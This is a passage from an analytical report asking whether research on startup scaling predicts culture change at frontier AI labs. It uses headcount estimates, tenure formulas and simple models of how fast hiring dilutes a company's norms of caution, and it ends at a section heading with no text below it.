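# Whether technology startup scaling patterns predict culture change at frontier AI labs

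## What does research say about culture in growing technology firms?

A technology startup that grows from a few dozen people to several thousand usually changes how it works. It adds managers and rules, and soon most of the staff have never met the founders. Management researchers have written about these changes since at least the early 1970s. Most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems grew from hundreds of employees to thousands between 2022 and 2026. Much of how they handle the risks of their products depends on internal judgement, such as how long to test a model or when to delay a launch, so a change in their culture could affect many people outside the companies. Research on ordinary startups may help predict whether such a change is coming.

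A frontier AI lab is a company, or part of one, that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in December 2015. A nonprofit foundation still controls the company, and Microsoft, other investors and employees hold shares in it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. Its owners are its founders, staff and outside investors, including Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with the Google Brain team in 2023. Meta has run an AI research group since 2013 and gathered its model-building work into Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, and it is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, started in 2023 and grew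 out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Research on startups applies less directly to the Google and Meta labs because they sit inside large companies that have long had formal systems.

### Culture, culture change and scaling

Culture means the norms and assumptions that members of an organization share and pass on. It shows in what they do when aims conflict. For example, leaders of AI labs routinely say that they value both safety and speed, which is easy to say until a worrying test result arrives three days before a launch and the team has to choose between them.

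Culture change is a lasting shift in those norms, and it can take several forms. People may come to see a week's delay for extra testing as excessive when they once thought it normal. The norm may stay the same, but a smaller share of the staff may hold it. Or everyone may still agree with the norm but no longer object when a colleague breaks it. Outsiders will find this last form the hardest to detect because the mission statement hasn't changed.

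Researchers define scaling in different ways. *What is Scaling?* (Bohan, Tippmann and colleagues), which draws on interviews with 41 experts, defines it as a time-limited process of exponential growth, ideally with output rising faster than input. *Organizational scaling, scalability, and scale-up* (Coviello, Autio and colleagues, 2024) treats it as an organizational process, distinct from the capability to scale and the phase in which a firm scales. *Looking inside the black box of digital firm scaling* (Brown et al., 2024) treats scaling as involving a structural transformation, so a firm can grow rapidly without scaling.

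The disagreement matters in practice because a company can multiply its sales while hiring few people, and most theories of culture change are about people. The scaling patterns relevant to culture are changes that recur across firms as they grow, such as more written rules or a falling share of early staff.

### Six patterns

Six such patterns come up repeatedly in research on growing firms.

1. Formalization. Informal coordination depends on people knowing and talking to one another, and the number of pairs who would have to talk rises much faster than headcount. Managers, job descriptions, written rules and set procedures take over the work that conversation used to do.
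2. Dilution by newcomers. When people join faster than veterans can pass on the founding norms, those who do not yet hold the norms come to outnumber those who do. Newcomers then learn how to behave largely from other newcomers.
3. Separate subcultures. People spend their days with colleagues in the same function or the same office, and take their idea of good work from them. A company that once had one set of norms ends up with several.
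4. More weight for commercial aims. Investors who pay for growth expect a return, and many obtain board seats from which to press for it. The firm also hires sales, finance and product staff, whose jobs depend on commercial results.
5. Selective exit. Employees who joined for the founding purpose lose most when the firm moves away from it, so they are the likeliest to leave. The remaining staff are on average more comfortable with the new direction, which makes the next step in it easier.
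6. Persistence of the founder imprint. Founders' early choices about whom to hire and how to supervise them constrain later choices, because each new practice has to fit the existing ones. People who like the arrangement join and stay, and the original design can outlast the founders themselves.

### How strong the evidence is

Formalization is the best-supported pattern. Davila (2005), in *An exploratory study on the emergence of management control systems*, links it to the number of possible pairs of employees, which is N(N − 1)/2 for N employees. Fifty people make 1,225 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and three thousand make about 4.5 million. Davila examined when young high-technology firms adopted formal systems for managing staff. Larger and older firms were more likely to have them, as were firms with venture capital and firms that had replaced the founder as chief executive.

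Castillo (2011), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Antonio Davila, George Foster and Ning Jia studied 78 California companies, many of them venture-backed. They concluded that most firms need to move from management by personality to structured systems somewhere between 50 and 100 employees. A manager at one of the companies told the researchers that management by personality could get through "one floor and two walls". Young companies that adopted structured systems early grew three times faster than competitors and changed chief executives less often.

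That last finding supports the benefits of formal systems less strongly than it appears to, because a firm that expects to grow has reason to install systems in advance, and investors who pick promising firms also push them to formalize. Davila and Foster (2007), in *Management control systems in early-stage startup companies*, report that firms with more employees adopted systems faster, but also that the rate of adoption affected the number of employees. Davila explicitly warns in the earlier paper that its tests show association and cannot prove causation. For forecasting, it is enough that size and formal systems arrive together. But an AI lab with several thousand staff is so far above the 50-to-100 range that finding more rules there barely tests the pattern.

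The evidence that growing firms develop separate subcultures, with different norms in different functions or sites, is much weaker. Bort, Wiklund and Yu (2025), in *Firm growth and the job satisfaction of the startup workforce*, matched company records to 7,962 anonymous employee reviews of 263 US startups on Glassdoor, an employer-review website. They argue that cliques form when managers cannot integrate new hires quickly enough, and they point to the conflict between engineers who care about product quality and marketers who want more features. Their exploratory text analysis linked rapid hiring to complaints about office politics, poor support, micromanagement and a workforce skewed toward one gender or race. Separate subcultures might well produce such complaints, but the study did not measure whether norms differed between functions or sites. One indirect clue about sites is Davila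 and Foster's finding that startups with international operations adopted management systems faster, as one would expect if informal understandings do not spread easily between offices.

Most of what researchers know about the founder imprint comes from one project, the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley in the 1990s. Interviewers asked founders what model of organization they had in mind at the start, and asked current chief executives what model they had in mind now. The researchers coded each answer as a "blueprint" with three parts: what was supposed to tie employees to the firm (affection, interesting work or money), how managers would control the work, and what criteria the firm would use to choose recruits.

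Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) compared the two sets of answers in *Labor Pains* and found that the founder's and the chief executive's blueprints matched on all three points in 44% of firms. Well over half of the firms still run by a founder had kept the blueprint intact, compared with about a quarter of firms with a later chief executive. The founder's original blueprint also predicted how much management and administration a firm had years afterwards, while the current chief executive's did not. So even formalization, the most regular of the six patterns, varies in degree with what the founders wanted. In an earlier paper from the project, *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan traced how founders' models shaped personnel management in 100 Bay Area firms.

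Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, argue that a new blueprint and an outside chief executive each destabilize a young firm. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) summarized an analysis of more than 150 startups, in which companies that altered the founder's blueprint were three times more likely to fail than those that kept it. By the standards of the field, this is fairly strong evidence that changing the blueprint puts a firm at risk. Its major limitation is that the blueprints in these studies are ways of employing people. The Stanford data do not show whether a commitment to caution lasts as well as a habit of hiring for cultural fit.

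The same project supplies the main evidence for selective exit. A firm's blueprint could change on three points. For each point that changed, the share of staff with six months' tenure or less was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share with five years or more was about 4.6 points lower. Baron and colleagues had controlled for overall turnover, so they read the gap as a sign that it was especially veterans who were leaving, and called this "old guard disenchantment". Turnover was especially high in firms that abandoned a family-like model or one built around elite specialists, though only a handful of firms made each kind of switch. The evidence for selective exit is moderate. The tenure figures fit it, but the researchers had no records of who left or why. They also could not date the blueprint changes, so high turnover may sometimes have come first.

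Research on the growing weight of commercial aims in startups covers changes in control well but changes in norms poorly. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reported that startups with venture capital set up cash and operating budgets sooner than individually funded ones. *Prominent Investor Influence on Startup* describes Hellmann and Puri's study of 170 California startups, which tied investors' involvement to turnover among chief executives. In the Stanford panel, employee turnover rose with the time since a firm first took venture capital. That effect faded once Baron and colleagues accounted for the current chief executive's blueprint, which suggests that investors influence turnover by changing how the firm is run. None of this shows staff giving up a social purpose for a commercial one. The panel's firms were in fields such as software, semiconductors and medical technology,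 and most presumably meant to make money from the start.

The idea that rapid hiring dilutes a firm's culture has a clear logic, but little direct observation supports it. In *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, Harrison and Carroll used a mathematical model to simulate hiring, socialization and departure, and found that the flow of people in and out plays a central part in what happens to a culture. In the Glassdoor sample, job satisfaction rose with headcount growth up to about 138% a year and fell beyond that. The effect was modest, and job satisfaction doesn't measure which norms employees hold, so these field data test the idea only indirectly.

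### The firms that nobody could study

Nearly all of this work is subject to survivorship bias, because researchers can only study firms that lived long enough to answer a survey, and those firms may differ from the ones that disappeared. The Stanford project required at least ten employees. In the first round, its researchers wrote to 250 firms. Some had already closed, moved away or been bought, and 109 agreed to take part. Of the 173 firms that eventually joined, 101 supplied usable figures on turnover. The Glassdoor study began with 2,053 young companies and ended with 263, in part because small or obscure firms attract few reviews. Davila's 2005 paper uses the Stanford project's database, so it is not an independent check on the other Stanford results.

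This research leaves out ordinary firms. Most startups struggle to increase their revenue at all, according to IESE Insight's account of a study that tracked more than 158,000 young companies for up to five years. Fast growth also seldom lasts. In *The Challenge of Early-Stage Companies Sustaining High Growth*, Davila, Foster and colleagues found that only about 30% of the companies in seven published high-growth rankings stayed on a list for two years running.

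If firms that drop the founder's blueprint fail three times as often as firms that keep it, a sample of surviving firms contains too few that dropped it, which makes the founder's imprint look more durable than it was. The frontier labs are themselves extreme survivors, which also makes it hard to choose companies to compare them with.

### From a pattern to a prediction

DeSantola and Gulati (2017), in *Scaling*, reviewed research on how growing ventures organize themselves and found two narratives, one in which features of the organization endure to a surprising degree and another in which they change dramatically. The idea that founders leave a lasting imprint fits the first narrative, and the idea that newcomers dilute the culture fits the second. Anyone who accepts both can explain any outcome at a lab after the fact, by crediting the founders if early norms last or the newcomers if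 they fade. It is therefore true that startups change as they grow, but this doesn't help forecast what will happen to a lab's culture. DeSantola (2019), in *The Dynamics of New Venture Development*, still found that only limited work had systematically explored how ventures evolve over time.

The Stanford results suggest one way to reconcile the two. Blueprints mostly survived under founders and mostly changed under their successors, and where they changed, veterans seem to have left. Founding norms might therefore survive a lot of hiring as long as leaders keep to the original model, but disappear quickly once leaders abandon it, because the veterans who would have taught the newcomers have left. This is an inference from how small firms employed people in the 1990s, and it could turn out to be wrong.

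A testable prediction about culture needs a norm, a direction of change, a date and an observable sign. "The lab will become more corporate" gives only a rough direction. Suppose a lab's norm is to publish a model's safety test results no later than the day of its release. Dilution implies that this norm will weaken as the share of new staff rises. A forecaster could predict that, for the last four major models the lab releases before the end of 2027, the median delay between release and publication will exceed two weeks. The founder imprint implies a delay close to zero.

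The number of written safety policies is a poor sign of culture change, because any growing company produces more documents as it formalizes, whatever its staff believe. A sign is more informative when following the norm requires the company to give something up, such as a launch date or a customer. A late report may have other causes, such as an understaffed testing team, so one missed date is weak evidence. Repeated missed dates are stronger evidence, and a comparison between a lab that hired very fast and one that did not is stronger still, though it requires knowing how fast each lab has grown.

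## How fast have the AI labs grown, and whom have they hired?

Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, so on average its staff tripled every year. OpenAI went from 375 employees in February 2023 to about 4,500 in March 2026, slightly more than doubling every year. Google grew about as fast as OpenAI when Google was the same size, and Anthropic has grown faster than either.

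### How reliable the counts are

Private companies in the United States do not have to publish their headcount, so most figures for the labs come from journalists or data firms' estimates. Anthropic is legally liable for false statements in its registration filing, the document a US company submits to regulators before selling shares to the public, so the two headcounts in it are the most reliable. The filing gives roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

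The best source for 2023 is The Information, a technology news site, which reported that Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 during the year and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. According to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year. His figures connect The Information's report to the filing.

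Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026) gives much higher numbers for the early years. Revelio, which sells workforce data, estimates 1,341 employees at the end of 2024, 43% more than the filing. It estimates 729 for the end of 2023, more than twice The Information's figure, and its growth figures imply 447 for the end of 2022, when The Information counted 85. The gap then narrows, and Revelio's estimate of 4,747 for June 2026 fits well with the filing's figure of 5,300 for three months later.

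Revelio Labs may be counting people who are not employees. It places 133 Anthropic workers in Sub-Saharan Africa with a median salary of $14,000, which looks more like contract work than a staff job. Whatever the cause, an overcount that shrinks over time makes growth look slower than it was. Revelio Labs estimates that Anthropic grew by 84% in 2024, while the filing and The Information together imply about 213%. Such estimates can also be too low. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* lists 464 people in December 2025, when OpenAI had more than 3,000.

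Journalists' counts have a different weakness, which is that they go out of date. The Information publishes organization charts of the labs with headcounts. Its chart *Anthropic* (Pasricha, 2025) listed more than 2,000 employees in November 2025, and The Information updated the figure to around 3,000 in May 2026. The May figure was probably already out of date, because if it were right, Anthropic would have added some 2,300 people in the next four and a half months.

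The most recent figure for OpenAI has the same problem. Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported more than 3,000 employees in November 2025. Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. That would take a net gain of nearly 400 people a month. The Information's chart still showed roughly 4,500 in July, so either hiring had stalled or nobody had updated the number. CIO&Leader's *OpenAI plans to scale upto 8,000 employees by 2026*, a trade press article, gives more than 1,500 for late 2024.

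| Lab | Date | Employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | The Information |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | Company filing, quoted by EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | November 2025 | More than 2,000 | Pasricha |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | 4,747 (estimate) | Revelio Labs |
| Anthropic | September 30, 2026 | About 5,300 | Company filing, quoted by EconoTimes |
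| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | The Information |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | The Information |
| OpenAI | Late 2024 | More than 1,500 | CIO&Leader |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | More than 3,000 | Palazzolo and Muppidi |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 | Tetley |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind had about 5,600 employees in September 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier, according to The Information. Much of that growth came from reorganization within Google. *Google DeepMind's Expanding Org* (Woo) describes how DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, took over the team behind the Gemini chatbot, the team that makes Google's tools for AI developers, and research groups from other parts of Google. These employees were new to DeepMind but already used to working at Google, so they probably changed DeepMind's culture differently from outside hires.

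Meta's AI unit has no comparable figure. Reuters' *Meta to cut around 600 roles in its Superintelligence Labs AI unit* (2025), citing an Axios report on an internal memo, describes a unit of several thousand roles. The cuts affected Meta's older AI research group and its product and infrastructure teams, but not the newly formed TBD Lab. In May 2026 Meta laid off about 8,000 people companywide. NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) cites a source who said the roles of another 7,000 would change as part of Meta's shift toward AI. After a change like that, the size of Meta's AI staff depends mostly on which employees are counted as working on AI.

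Employee counts for xAI are too inconsistent to use. Two versions of the company's page on TrueUp, a job-listing tracker, list the same 225 open jobs, but one gives 1,900 employees and the other 4,000. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at x ai?* (2026) gives 4,657, but for a New York company founded in 2014, nine years before Musk launched xAI.

### Is this growth unusual?

Google and Facebook are useful comparisons because both grew very fast and published their headcounts when they went public. Google had 284 employees at the end of 2001 and 1,907 when it filed to go public in 2004. By the end of that year it had 3,021, according to Publishers Weekly (2005). Facebook's filing listed 1,218 employees in 2009, 2,127 in 2010 and 3,200 at the end of 2011 (Los Angeles Times, *Facebook's IPO filing, by the numbers*, 2012).

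The periods differ in length, so the table below converts the growth in each one to a yearly factor, the number by which staff multiplied in an average year. For a period of *m* months, the factor is (end ÷ start)^(12/*m*). For example, Anthropic's staff multiplied by 5.6 in the 21 months to September 2026, a factor of about 2.7 a year.

| Company | Period | Employees | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
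| Anthropic | 2023 | 85 to 300 | 3.5 |
| Anthropic | 2024 | 300 to 940 | 3.1 |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | February 2023 to March 2026 | 375 to 4,500 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | Late 2024 to November 2025 | 1,500 to 3,000 | About 2 |
| Google DeepMind | September 2023 to September 2025 | 2,500 to 5,600 | 1.5, including transfers |
| Google | End of 2001 to end of 2004 | 284 to 3,021 | 2.2 |
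| Google | March to December 2004 | 1,907 to 3,021 | 1.8 |
| Facebook | 2010 | 1,218 to 2,127 | 1.7 |
| Facebook | 2011 | 2,127 to 3,200 | 1.5 |

Google took three years to grow from about 300 people to about 3,000. OpenAI grew across nearly the same range in at most 33 months. Anthropic took a little over two years, if it grew steadily between the two dates in its filing.

The labs stand out more once they pass a thousand people, a size at which growth usually slows. Facebook's staff grew by 75% in 2010, 50% in 2011 and, according to its updated filing, 46% in the year to March 2012. Anthropic's staff grew by roughly 170% a year as it went from about 940 people to 5,300. That rate is above the 138% or so beyond which job satisfaction fell in the Glassdoor study of US startups, while OpenAI's average of about 124% is below it.

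On headcount alone, Google is a fair precedent for OpenAI, but a forecast for Anthropic has to go beyond what either company experienced. Both comparisons are with firms that became giants, so they show only that the labs' growth is fast even among the most successful companies. Other AI startups also hired quickly in 2023. The Information reported that Cohere, which develops language models, grew from 150 people to 275 that year, and Synthesia, which makes video software, from 139 to 300.

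Amodei said in November 2024 that Anthropic had deliberately reduced hiring after its first big expansion, on the principle that "talent density beats talent mass". Revelio Labs' quarterly estimates, which are probably better at tracking changes in growth than at measuring size, show the effect, but it lasted only a few months. Growth fell to about 14% in the last quarter of 2024, the lowest in the series, then returned to 20% in the next quarter and reached about 28% by the third quarter of 2025.

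Google and Facebook both told investors that growth might damage their culture. Google's 2004 *Form S-1* warned that more complex management structures could make the culture harder to maintain, and Facebook used nearly the same words in 2012. Such warnings are partly legal boilerplate, so they are poor evidence that any damage occurred. They are better evidence of what each company feared losing. Google named innovation, creativity and teamwork, and Facebook named its ability to launch new products quickly. Neither passage mentions caution, the trait that people outside the AI labs have most reason to worry about losing. The managers and procedures that slow a company down could even protect caution.

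### Where the new staff came from

Many of OpenAI's technical staff previously worked at companies with large machine-learning research units, such as Google, Nvidia and Meta, according to The Information. Amodei said that Anthropic had concentrated on hiring senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast. These experienced recruits bring habits from their previous employers, and may introduce the norms of large technology companies to the labs. The theory that newcomers dilute a culture usually assumes instead that they arrive without habits and copy the people around them.

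OpenAI has also bought whole teams. Tetley lists four companies it recently bought or agreed to buy, including Astral, which makes tools for programmers, and Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing and securing AI agents. People who arrive together already share a way of working, so a separate subculture can survive more easily inside the larger company.

### Research, engineering, sales and policy

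The evidence on what the new staff do is much weaker than the evidence on how many there are. Revelio Labs puts 36% of Anthropic's workforce in sales and marketing, 35% in finance and operations, and 29% in engineering. Its breakdown has no category for research or policy, so it must have counted those people under other headings. Its growth figures are also inconsistent, since it reports that the fastest-growing function grew by 40% while the workforce as a whole grew by 146%.

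When Google filed to go public in 2004, about 50% of its employees worked in sales and marketing, 31% in research and development and 18% in administration. By the end of that year the company had grown by more than half, but the research and development share was little changed at 33%. If Revelio Labs is even roughly right about Anthropic, its mix of staff is now similar to that of a search company funded by advertising. But the contractors who may be inflating Revelio's total for Anthropic could also be distorting the split, and because the breakdown lacks a research category, it isn't safe to conclude that fewer than a third of Anthropic's staff do technical work.

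The available sources describe OpenAI's hiring plan but don't break down its existing staff. OpenAI planned to hire mostly for product development, engineering, research and sales, according to Tetley. CIO&Leader adds legal, policy and global operations. The Slop News, in a second-hand account of the Financial Times report, also mentions a push into "technical ambassadorship", meaning staff who help businesses use OpenAI's tools. That fits with Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026), which links the expansion to a drive to sell to businesses, a market where OpenAI had been losing customers to Anthropic.

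None of these accounts gives the number of hires planned for each function, which matters because researchers can become a smaller part of a company without any of them leaving. If, for example, a quarter of OpenAI's 4,500 employees were researchers in March 2026 and one in ten of the next 3,500 hires were too, the research staff would grow from 1,125 to 1,475, but its share of the company would fall from 25% to 18%. Whether that would weaken researchers' influence depends on who makes the decisions, since a small research group can still delay a launch if its leaders have the authority.

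## What does very fast hiring do to a culture?

How much very fast hiring dilutes a norm depends on how many newcomers a company takes in and what they believe. Simple arithmetic gives a good estimate of the number. It is much harder to find out what newcomers believe when they arrive and how much their beliefs change afterwards.

### How fast can a company absorb people?

The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that a firm's existing managers limit how fast it can grow. A firm with enough money can buy equipment quickly and hire managers away from competitors, but those managers won't know the firm or one another. *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* (2007) sets out her reasoning. Experienced insiders must at least know and approve the firm's plans, even if they don't control every detail, and newcomers cannot yet work with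 them as a team. The insiders have to spend time bringing the new managers in, which leaves less time to run the firm. If they take on too many at once, the firm's existing work suffers.

Penrose's limit applies to a firm's rate of growth, not its size, because this year's recruits can help train next year's. It implies that a firm that has just grown very fast will tend to slow down while its managers catch up, at least if they have some foresight. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* calls this slowdown the "Penrose effect". Anthropic's deliberate cut in hiring in 2024, after its first big expansion, fits the pattern. But its growth recovered within months, and headcounts can't show whether the company had absorbed its new managers by then or accepted the drawbacks of growing before it had.

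Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, argued that competitors can't simply copy a successful firm because its most important resources have to be built up over time and can't be bought. One obstacle to copying is what they called time compression diseconomies, meaning that doing something in half the time costs more, or works less well, than doing it at the normal pace. Students on a one-year business degree may learn less than students on a two-year degree, even if the shorter course doubles everything except the time.

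Shared norms seem to be a resource of this kind. A company that triples in a year has to teach its norms to twice as many people as it started with, so it is in much the same position as a competitor trying to copy them. Dierickx and Cool list two other effects that make this harder. Resources erode without upkeep, as norms do when veterans leave. Firms that already have a lot of a resource also find it easier to add more, so a company with few veterans per newcomer is at a disadvantage. An entry in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* adds absorption constraints to the explanation, which are limits on how much a firm can take in at once.

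Newcomers take at least several months to settle in. *Large-Scale Analysis of New Employee Network Dynamics* (2023) found that, compared with longer-serving employees, new hires at one company had contact with fewer colleagues each week, communicated less with them and had less varied connections. The differences shrank over time but were still statistically significant after 24 weeks. The study measured contact, not norms, and well-connected employees may still disagree with their colleagues. But people learn norms largely from colleagues, so someone who knows few of them has probably had less chance to learn those norms.

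There is also some evidence that growth overloads managers, as Penrose expected. In the Glassdoor study of US startups, Bort and colleagues found that sales growth affected job satisfaction through problems with managers' performance. This effect is separate from that of headcount growth, and the labs' sales have also grown very fast.

### The newcomer share

The newcomer share is the fraction of staff who joined within the past year. Suppose that a company starts the year with N employees and that a fraction *a* of them leave before the year ends. Then (1 − *a*)N of the original staff remain. If headcount has multiplied by a factor G, the company now has GN employees, and the original staff make up (1 − *a*)/G of the total. Everyone else is a newcomer, so

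newcomer share = 1 − (1 − *a*)/G.

People who join and leave within the same year don't affect the result, because they are absent from both the opening and the closing count.

Calvin French-Owen, a startup founder who worked at OpenAI as an engineer, joined in May 2024 and left in June 2025, according to Gizmodo. He wrote afterwards that the company had grown from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year, and that by then he was "in the top 30% by tenure". If the company tripled and lost 10% of its original staff, the formula gives a newcomer share of 1 − 0.9/3, or 70%. The other 30% would have joined before him or at about the same time, which matches his report.

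The match is less impressive than it looks, because any modest rate of departure gives a figure close to French-Owen's. Even if nobody had left, he would have been in the top 33%. Retention data suggest that 10% was too low for OpenAI. *#2 AI Labs*, a summary of staff retention at the labs, reports that 67% of OpenAI's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 80% at Anthropic. At a constant rate of departure, OpenAI's figure means a yearly loss of about 18%, because 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.67. The newcomer share would then be 73%, putting French-Owen in the top 27%, which still fits what he wrote.

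His headcounts put OpenAI above 3,000 people by mid-2025, several months before The Information reported "more than 3,000". So that November count was probably low, and OpenAI probably grew faster over the previous year than the press figures imply.

The formula also shows that, at these speeds, growth affects the newcomer share much more than turnover does. For a company that triples in a year, doubling the yearly staff loss from 10% to 20% raises the newcomer share only from 70% to 73%. With a 10% loss, newcomers become the majority once a company grows by more than 80% a year.

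The number of newcomers per veteran better reflects the burden that Penrose described. A company of constant size that replaces 10% of its staff each year has nine veterans for every newcomer. A company that triples in a year with the same departures has about 2.3 newcomers for every veteran, so each veteran has about 21 times as many people to teach. The same ratio applies to managers if their number grows at the same rate as the staff.

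### How long has the typical employee been there?

The newcomer share uses a one-year cutoff. Median tenure, the length of service that half the staff exceed, requires no cutoff and has an equally simple formula under steady growth.

Let headcount grow continuously at a rate *r* and let employees leave at a rate *d*, both per year. The company must hire at a rate of *r* + *d* to replace leavers and still grow. Consider the people it hired *t* years ago. That group was smaller than today's intake by a factor of e^(−*rt*), because the whole company was smaller, and only a fraction e^(−*dt*) of the group is still there. The number of employees at each length of service therefore falls off as e^(−(*r* + *d*)*t*), and the share of staff who have been there longer than *t* years is also e^(−(*r* + *d*)*t*). Setting that share to one half gives

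median tenure = ln 2/(*r* + *d*).

Setting *t* to one year gives the newcomer-share formula again, since e^*r* is G and e^(−*d*) is 1 − *a*.

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November 2026 that median tenure at Anthropic was roughly nine months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that he based this on the company's young age and rapid growth, and that Anthropic has not disclosed a figure. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees to about 5,300 in the 21 months to September 2026, a continuous growth rate of 0.99 per year. Keeping 80% of hires for two years gives an exit rate of 0.11 per year. With these rates, the formula gives a median tenure of 0.693/(0.99 + 0.11) years, or about seven and a half months.

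Kedrosky's estimate is therefore about right, though perhaps a little long. Steady growth at that rate would give a median of 8.4 months even if nobody had ever left. But Anthropic may not have grown steadily. A median of nine months at the end of September would require about 2,900 employees at the end of 2025, while steady growth implies about 2,500. The Information's count of more than 2,000 in November 2025 is compatible with both. If hiring slowed in October and November 2026, that would also have lengthened the median by the time Kedrosky wrote.

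The table applies both formulas to the growth rates of the labs and two earlier companies. The losses for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the two-year retention figures. The 10% loss in the other rows is an assumption.

| Company and period | Yearly growth factor | Yearly loss | Newcomer share | Median tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, end of 2024 to September 2026 | 2.7 | 11% | 67% | 7.6 months |
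| OpenAI, February 2023 to March 2026 | 2.2 | 18% | 63% | 8.3 months |
| Google, end of 2001 to end of 2004 | 2.2 | 10% | 59% | 9.3 months |
| Facebook, 2011 | 1.5 | 10% | 40% | 16 months |
| A company of constant size | 1.0 | 10% | 10% | 6.6 years |

The estimated median tenures at OpenAI and Anthropic are close partly because OpenAI's higher turnover offsets about half of the difference in their growth rates. Google's median tenure was about nine months when it went public, so a very new workforce isn't unique to AI labs. The same calculation implies that about 40% of Anthropic's employees have been there for less than 24 weeks. In the communication study, new hires still differed measurably from their colleagues after 24 weeks.

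Kedrosky argued that so many recent hires could put pressure on a company that presents itself as mission-driven. He also pointed out that early employees may hold stock they received at much lower prices than later ones did. He gave no figures, but if he is right, Anthropic's longer-serving staff are wealthier as well as more experienced. Employees who are already rich can better afford to object to a launch or resign over it than newcomers whose shares have yet to gain much.

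### What newcomers do to a norm

A company could triple in size each year without losing a norm if every recruit already held it, so a high share of newcomers doesn't by itself mean that the norm has weakened. Harrison and Carroll's model, first published in 1991, simulates how hiring, socialization and turnover combine to shape a company's culture. In the model, employees differ in how well they fit the culture management wants. The company can select recruits who fit well, managers and colleagues can change them after they arrive, and employees who still don't fit may leave.

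LaPlante (2006), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Carroll's summary that the strongest effects in the merger simulations came from careful selection of recruits, socialization by management, and alienation, the model's term for employees choosing to leave because they don't fit in. Very fast hiring resembles a merger in that many people from elsewhere arrive in a short time. But a company that is hiring can choose its recruits one by one, so selection should matter even more in hiring than in a merger.

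An invented example shows how the parts work together. Score each employee's attachment to a norm from 0 to 1. Early staff average 0.9 and recruits arrive at 0.6. During the first year, recruits move half of the way toward the early staff, to 0.75. If newcomers make up 70% of the company at the end of the year, the average is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.75 ≈ 0.80.

If recruits arrive at 0.8 instead, they reach 0.85 and the average stays near 0.87. Better socialization helps less in this example, because if recruits arrive at 0.6 but move three quarters of the way, the average is about 0.85.

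One year of very fast hiring therefore does only moderate damage. Repetition has a larger effect, because next year's recruits learn from a company that has already changed. If recruits keep arriving at 0.6 and always move halfway toward the current average, the gap between the company's average and 0.6 shrinks by 35% each year, and the average falls from 0.90 to 0.80, then 0.73, then 0.68. In a company of constant size with 10% newcomers, the gap shrinks by only 5% a year, and the average is still about 0.86 after three years. The norm drifts toward the recruits' starting level in both companies, but much faster in the growing one.

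This result depends on whom the recruits copy. If managers keep teaching the original standard of 0.9, every group of recruits reaches 0.75, however far the rest of the company has drifted, and the average settles at 0.75 instead of 0.6. This may explain why socialization by management had such a strong effect in the simulations, and why colleagues, who pass on whatever they currently believe, are less useful for preserving a founding norm.

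Anthropic's leaders seem to be trying something similar. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, says he spends up to 40% of his time making sure the company's culture is good (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*). But by the estimate above, about 3,500 of the company's employees in September 2026 had been there for less than a year. He can tell all of them what he thinks at once, but he can't watch how each of them handles a bad test result, so most of them will learn how to do that from their own managers, many of whom are probably new as well.

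Selection has the same difficulty, because a company that grows fast needs many interviewers. *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate*, published by the venture capital firm SignalFire, reports that Anthropic's interviewers must have worked there for at least 30 days and completed training on its culture and values. At the company's recent rate of growth, the 30-day rule excludes only about 9% of staff, so consistent standards depend mostly on the training.

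Harrison and Carroll's third strong effect, the departure of people who don't fit, could help or harm a norm of caution. Their departure makes a company more uniform around whatever management wants. Impatient employees leave if leaders want caution, but those who keep asking for more tests leave if leaders come to care more about speed. Veterans in the Stanford data left through the same process when firms changed their founders' blueprint. Carroll urged caution about encouraging misfits to leave, because the finding rests on specific assumptions in a theoretical model.

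The model also leaves out pressure such as deadlines. It gives employees a level of attachment to the culture, but a norm that scores 0.8 in a quiet month may affect behavior much less in the week of a launch. The numbers in the example are useful for comparing policies, such as more careful selection and slower growth, but they can't predict what a lab will do.

### The case for growing this fast

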